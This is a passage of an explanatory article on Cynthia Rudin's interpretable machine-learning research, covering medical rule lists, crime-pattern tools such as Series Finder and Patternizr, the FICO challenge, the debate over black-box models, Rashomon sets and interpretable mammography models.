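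| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | 0.677 | 0.671 | 0.701 |
| Decision tree (CART) | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.581 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.755 | 0.739 |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.753 |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.773 |
| Many rule lists combined | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.778 |

The rule list beat both of the doctors' scores, although its lead over CHADS₂ among men was tiny. The comparison also favored the rule list, because it was trained on patients from the same database as the test cases, while the points in the older scores were fixed.

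Only a combination of many lists matched the random forest, a black-box method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and Letham and colleagues acknowledge that this combination is no longer interpretable. The single list that a doctor could read was slightly less accurate, and the gap was larger among men. These results are less favorable than the paper's abstract suggests when it describes the method as on par with the top algorithms.

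### Series Finder

The Cambridge police wanted help finding burglaries by the same offender. Crime analysts did this by reading each day's reports and trying to remember similar ones, which could take hours. In *Learning to Detect Patterns of Crime*, Wang, Rudin and colleagues designed an algorithm called Series Finder to imitate that process. The data covered 4,855 housebreaks between 1997 and 2006 and recorded details such as the place, time, type of building, means of entry, whether the burglar ransacked the home and whether anyone was in. They also included some information about suspects and victims. Analysts had already grouped some of the crimes into 51 series.

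The algorithm compares two crimes on each detail and combines the results into a weighted average. Rare matches count for more, so two burglaries with the residents at home are rated more alike than two in empty homes. Each detail's weight is the product of its usefulness across all series, which the algorithm learns from the analysts' past groupings, and its consistency within the series at hand. If a burglar always pries open front doors, the means of entry gets more weight.

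A series then grows from a "seed" of a few known crimes:

1. Compare each candidate crime with every crime in the series so far.
2. Combine the similarities into one number, and tentatively add the candidate with the highest.
3. Recalculate the weights for this series.
4. Check how well the crimes hang together. If the series has become too loose, remove the last crime and stop. Otherwise, repeat.

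Burglars change their habits, so the second step can give more weight to the crimes in a series that a candidate most resembles. It raises each similarity to a power d, averages the results and takes the d-th root. Suppose a series has four crimes. One candidate has a similarity of 0.9 to the latest crime and 0.1 to the other three, while another has 0.4 to all four. With d = 1, which gives a plain average, they score 0.3 and 0.4. With d = 4, they score about 0.64 and 0.4, so the first candidate ranks higher and the series can follow a burglar who has just started carrying a crowbar. The P-Norm Push, which ranked the manholes, uses powers in a similar way.

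The analysts also provided their own weights for the details, based on experience. Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Patterns of Crime with Series Finder*, trained the algorithm on 35 series and tested it on the other 16. It clearly beat six versions of standard methods that used the analysts' weights. Those methods also did not adapt their weights to each series, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from learning the weights.

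The analysts then reviewed nine series that Series Finder had built, each starting from two crimes. They judged that 61 of the 67 crimes it added belonged, including nine they had not previously connected to the series. They also agreed that eight crimes in their original groupings did not belong, but found that the algorithm had wrongly left out three that did. The results are encouraging, but the analysts saw the algorithm's suggestions before deciding, and the algorithm had trained on all the existing series, including these nine.

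One of the nine was a run of apartment burglaries in 2004, mostly on weekdays during working hours. Series Finder added two burglaries from the same day and dropped one whose report described a Black male suspect. Wang and colleagues concluded that the offender was a white man, but only one of the remaining reports described a suspect.

### Patternizr

The New York City Police Department began using a similar tool, Patternizr, in December 2016. *Unlocking New York City Crime Insights using Relational Database Embeddings* (2020) describes it as designed around Series Finder, but Security Sales & Integration's *NYPD Reveals It Has Been Using an Algorithm* says a team at New York University inspired it.

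*A Recommendation Engine to Aid in Identifying Crime Patterns*, by Patternizr's developers Chohlas-Wood and Levine, supports a narrower link to Cambridge. They adopted the Cambridge work's methods for comparing times, places and categories such as building type, but not its procedure for growing a series of crimes. Patternizr compares one crime with every other and ranks the matches with a random forest of up to 220 trees.

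Experienced investigators told Patternizr's developers which details had helped them connect crimes. The written descriptions in crime reports were central, so Patternizr compares those too. The investigators tended to miss series that crossed precinct boundaries, so the developers left precincts out of the model. In tests on 150 past series for each of three crime types, Patternizr ranked at least one true match in the top ten about four-fifths of the time.

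Patternizr is a black box because nobody can follow how its hundreds of trees reach a score. For each match, it shows the distance, the time apart and a similarity score, but doesn't explain the score. It once linked two robberies in distant precincts. In each, a man stealing a drill had threatened or attacked an employee with a hypodermic needle. Chohlas-Wood and Levine can only say that the model "likely" used the weapon, the timing and words such as "drill". An analyst can still read the two reports side by side and judge the match.

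The main objection to such tools is that police records reflect past police decisions. If investigators were quicker to link crimes when the suspects were Black, a model that learns from those links could repeat the bias. Some of Patternizr's training examples came from arrests, which could add further bias. The same objection applies to Series Finder, whose data on suspects included race.

Chohlas-Wood and Levine reply that Patternizr does not use race or gender, that it uses only very coarse information about where a crime happened, and that people review every match before police act on it. They also checked the suspects' recorded race in the pairs that Patternizr recommended and found that no group appeared more often than in random pairs of crimes.

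This check could reveal a model that favors one group, but not a bias in the crime reports, because the random pairs come from the same reports. It also gives little information about whether the matches are equally accurate for every group. In Campus Safety's *NYPD Develops Algorithm to Help Spot Crime Patterns*, Christopher Dunn of the New York Civil Liberties Union called on the police to be open about such technology and let independent researchers audit it before using it on New Yorkers. The department disclosed Patternizr in March 2019, after using it for more than two years.

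## The lab at Duke, its people, partners and research

Rudin moved to Duke in 2016. Duke's faculty records page, *Cynthia D. Rudin*, lists her as a scholar in residence and then an associate professor that year, and a university profile from October 2016, *Cynthia Rudin*, gives the same year for her arrival. *Duke Magazine* and Kingery's *Duke computer scientist wins ‘Nobel Prize’ worth $1M for artificial intelligence work* give 2017, but the faculty records and the 2016 profile are better evidence.

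The group kept its MIT name for about five years. The notice for Rudin's March 2021 talk, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, still lists her as director of the Prediction Analysis Lab. The notice for her December 2021 talk, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, uses the new name, with the old one in brackets, so the change probably came between the two.

Rudin became a full professor in 2019. Her main department is computer science, and she also holds appointments in electrical and computer engineering, mathematics, statistical science, and biostatistics and bioinformatics. She held the Earl D. McLean, Jr. chair from 2022 to 2024 and has held the Gilbert, Louis, and Edward Lehrman chair since 2024. In 2021 she was an associate director of the Statistical and Applied Mathematical Sciences Institute (SAMSI).

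### Members, partners and money

The lab's publication list, *Papers & Code*, has 27 entries for 2025. Many come from long-running partnerships. Margo Seltzer works with the lab on decision trees, Ronald Parr on the theory of simple models, Brandon Westover on brain recordings, and Joseph Lo and Fides Schwartz on mammograms. Alexander Volfovsky and Sudeepa Roy work with Rudin on matching, which estimates the effect of a treatment by comparing people who are alike in other respects.

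The National Science Foundation gave Rudin a six-year, $480,000 CAREER award, which supported her work on ranking algorithms. The foundation also funds a program that she and the materials scientist Catherine Brinson set up to train doctoral students in AI and materials science, according to Duke University. A Duke fund paid for a $19,831 project on mammograms led by Barnett, who finished a doctorate with Rudin in 2023 and stayed on as a postdoc.

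Several of Rudin's coauthors on matching trained in Volfovsky's group. Volfovsky lists Harsh Parikh as a postdoc at Johns Hopkins, Marco Morucci as a postdoc at New York University and Vittorio Orlandi at Cubist Systematic Strategies, an investment firm.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, a contest that used real lending data. Contestants were supposed to build a complicated black box and then explain it, according to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*. The Duke team submitted an interpretable model instead.

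Their model sorted the features into groups that a loan officer would recognize. It calculated a small risk score for each group, then combined these scores into an overall risk. An online tool let users follow the whole calculation. For any applicant, it could also show similar past cases, the features that mattered most, and a short rule that agreed with the model.

FICO scored entries on how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, and on how long they took to go through. It honored teams from IBM, Duke and New York University, giving the Duke team a special recognition award. The contest is a good example for Rudin's side, though Duke was not the only team to avoid using a black box. IBM has described the method behind its winning entry, which produces short if-then rules, as directly interpretable.

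### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin made the general argument the same year in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the first version of a paper that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019.

Rudin criticizes the practice of keeping a black box and fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model can't always agree with the first, or nobody would need the first. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and a patient or defendant has no way to know which group they are in. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its own calculation is the explanation. Rudin argues that black boxes are often no more accurate for high-stakes decisions, although accuracy is the usual argument for them, and that people who understand a model can find its mistakes and improve it. She thinks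 people still use black boxes partly because companies can profit from secret models and because complicated models are easier to build. She suggests that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that courts in several US states use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica alleged that the score depends partly on race, which is hard to check because the formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues found a rule list that predicts about as well. The list predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three. Defendants might object to being judged by age and sex, but they could see how the prediction was made.

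Rudin has also become more wary of models. In the 2016 profile, which describes her earlier work on predicting reoffending, she said that "computers do not have the same biases that humans do." By 2021 she was citing flawed parole decisions and racially biased healthcare models as harms of black boxes. She has since written about criminal justice with the Duke law professor Brandon Garrett, including the 2024 law review article *The Right to a Glass Box*.

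The philosopher Alex John London made perhaps the strongest objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work, because trials showed that they were effective. London argues that where knowledge of causes is this patchy, proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation, and requiring interpretable models could lead to less accurate decisions for patients. His paper came out a few months before Rudin's journal article, but it challenges her central argument.

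Rudin answers that the trade-off is mostly imaginary. She told Kingery that her group had found "no loss in accuracy to gain interpretability" in high-stakes applications, as long as they optimized the models carefully. If that is right, London's argument rarely applies. But her claim is about particular datasets, so people have to check it on each new one. Her proposed rule also leaves open what to do when the black box is more accurate.

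Some evidence also goes against her claim that people can correct a model they understand. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. But the participants were not domain experts and, unlike the Con Edison engineers who rebuilt a model with Rudin, had no chance to change it.

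### The Squirrel AI award and the Guggenheim fellowship

In October 2021 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence named Rudin the second winner of its $1 million Squirrel AI Award, which an online education company funds. The association cited her "pioneering scientific work in the area of interpretable and transparent AI systems", her advocacy for such systems in areas like social justice and medical diagnosis, and the example she set for other researchers. Sources date the award to either 2021 or 2022.

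In April 2022, Rudin also received a Guggenheim fellowship, which is awarded for past achievements and future promise. Duke Magazine credits both honors to her persistence with interpretable models.

### Rashomon sets

In much of its recent theory, the lab tries to explain why a simple model could be as accurate as a complicated one, as Rudin claims. It uses the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given kind that predict a dataset about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

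Suppose a lender has records of 100 borrowers with three yes-or-no features. The last two columns give the number of defaults in two versions of the data, one noisier than the other:

| Late payment | High debt | Short credit history | Borrowers | Defaults (noisy) | Defaults (cleaner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Yes | No | No | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| No | Yes | No | 5 | 2 | 0 |
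| No | No | Yes | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 20 | 17 | 17 |

A model here is any way of predicting "default" or "no default" for each of the eight groups, so there are 2⁸ = 256 models. In the noisy data, the best model predicts the more common outcome in every group and makes 20 mistakes. Suppose the lender counts a model as about equally good if it makes at most three more mistakes than that. Reversing the prediction for any of the six small groups adds only one mistake, so the lender can reverse up to three of them. That gives 1 + 6 + 15 + 20 = 42 models in the Rashomon set.

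Some of these 42 are very simple. Predicting default for everyone with a late payment makes 21 mistakes, and using only high debt or only a short history makes 23. So no single feature is essential, although someone who saw only the late-payment model might think late payments were. Rudin told AIhub that looking at the whole set shows which features matter to all good models, to only some, or to none. People can also search the set for a model that meets another requirement, such as fairness.

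When there are many good models, they can disagree about the same person. A borrower whose only problem is a late payment can be a bad risk under one model and a good risk under another. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), by Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, deals with such disagreements, which its abstract describes as undermining trust.

Real Rashomon sets can be enormous. In 2022 Xin, Zhong and colleagues published the first method for listing every good decision tree below a certain size, and a companion tool, TimberTrek, lets people browse the results. The lab has since worked on speed, approximating the set for trees in a 2025 workshop paper and covering rule sets in one from July 2026. A rule set predicts "yes" if a case meets all the conditions of at least one rule.

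### Why noise helps simple models

In the cleaner version of the lender's data, the best model makes only 8 mistakes. Reversing the prediction for any small group now adds five mistakes, so the Rashomon set shrinks from 42 models to one. The late-payment model, which made one more mistake than the best model in the noisy data, now makes 13, five more than the best.

The same thing happens more generally. If chance reverses each outcome with probability ρ, a model with error rate e will on average have an error rate of

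ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

The gap between any two models is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. A gap of five percentage points shrinks to three with 20% noise and to one with 40% noise, and a one-point gap is hard to detect without a lot of data.

This explains why models become harder to tell apart, but not why a simple one might catch up completely. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, add the behavior of the person building the model:

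1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to another.
2. Complicated models then overfit more, so they do worse on new data.
3. An analyst who checks models on held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler kind.
4. Among simpler kinds of model, a larger share of the possible models tend to be good. This share is called the Rashomon ratio.

An earlier paper by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), offers a practical test. If several very different algorithms reach similar accuracy on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is likely worth searching for a simple model.

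Rudin told AIhub that she turned to proofs because people would not accept the experimental evidence, and "it's harder to argue with a mathematical proof". The proofs depend on noise in the data, but the kind of noise matters. Whether someone reoffends is partly unpredictable, so no model can use the missing information. If the noise comes from bad record-keeping, as much of it did at Con Edison, the better model still predicts what really happened more accurately, and cleaning the data may reveal the difference. The theory also gives less reason to expect simple models to succeed on clear photographs, where people rarely disagree about the answer.

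### Breast imaging

Medical images are harder for the lab to work with because a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist, so a short sum of pixels would be no easier to understand than a black box. The lab therefore uses neural networks, which learn complicated patterns from images, but restricts how they reach a conclusion.

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) built a network called IAIA-BL to assess breast masses, training it on 1,136 images from 484 Duke patients. Radiologists judge a mass partly by its edge, because masses with smooth edges are usually harmless and spikes suggest cancer. The network learns typical examples of each kind of edge from past cases. It compares parts of a new image with these examples, turns the similarities into a score for each kind of edge, and uses those scores to estimate the chance of cancer. Radiologists marked the relevant areas on some training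 images so that the network would not rely on healthy tissue.

A radiologist can look at the matching examples and reject a bad comparison. But nobody can fully follow how the network calculates the similarity, so the model is interpretable only after that step. The model classified the edges of masses in the Duke images as well as a black box did.

A 2025 study tested IAIA-BL on data from outside Duke: 425 mammograms from 207 women, supplied by the company iCAD, and 104 mammograms from 58 women at Emory University. IAIA-BL classified the edges of masses less accurately on both sets than at Duke, as did the black-box models used for comparison, but it still focused on the relevant parts of the masses. Interpretability did not prevent the usual drop in accuracy at a new hospital, though it may help radiologists notice the drop.

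The lab's other main project predicts cancer before there is a mass to examine. Mirai, a black box developed at MIT, uses a mammogram to estimate a woman's risk over the next one to five years. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues suspected that it relied heavily on differences between the two breasts. In *AsymMirai* (2024) they tested this by building a model that uses only those differences. The model keeps Mirai's early image-processing layers, compares matching areas of the left and right breasts, and bases its risk estimate on the area where they differ most, which it can show to a radiologist.

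They tested it on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients at Emory. The results are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Cancer within 1 year | Cancer within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| AsymMirai | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Mirai | 0.84 | 0.71 |

A single understandable asymmetry accounts for much of Mirai's ability. It can predict cancer years in advance, as Rudin told AIhub, but with an AUC of 0.66 it is far from a reliable forecast for any one woman. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was much higher, at 0.92, among the 183 patients for whom it kept highlighting the same tissue from one mammogram to the next. That group is small, so the figure needs confirming in a larger one.

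Mirai was more accurate over both periods, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2021 Rudin had listed medical imaging among the fields where interpretable models lose no accuracy. Here the interpretable model was five points less accurate, so London's question of how much accuracy to give up for an explanation applies. The lab is still working on the problem, and in a paper from April 2026 it tests ways of using radiologists' markings to train interpretable models.

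### Other research and the limits of interpretability

The lab still builds scoring systems, including a set from 2025 that predicts deaths in intensive care. Its students also study HIV, new materials, heart signals from wearable devices, and music that composers can adjust. The lab's most widely used software may be PaCMAP, which draws complicated datasets as two-dimensional maps and has more than 25,000 downloads a month.

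*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), by Zhong, Chen and Rudin, addresses the commercial objection that interpretable models are easy to copy. They look for ways to give each person a true explanation of a decision while revealing as little as possible about the rest of the model.

In the August 2026 interview, Rudin said black boxes are generally fine when mistakes matter little, as in advertising or labeling pictures of dogs. She also accepts them when a person can check and correct the output. For example, a black box can outline the organs in a medical scan because a doctor can see whether the lines are in the right place. A risk score doesn't meet this condition, because nobody can check it against the outcome until it is too late.

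She was much less certain about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. She said researchers have "no idea" how to make them interpretable because they do not yet know what interpretability would mean for these models. The lab has made a start with *It's LIT!* (2025), a workshop paper about having language models use tools that people can inspect. People can then check the tools' work, but the language model itself remains a black box.
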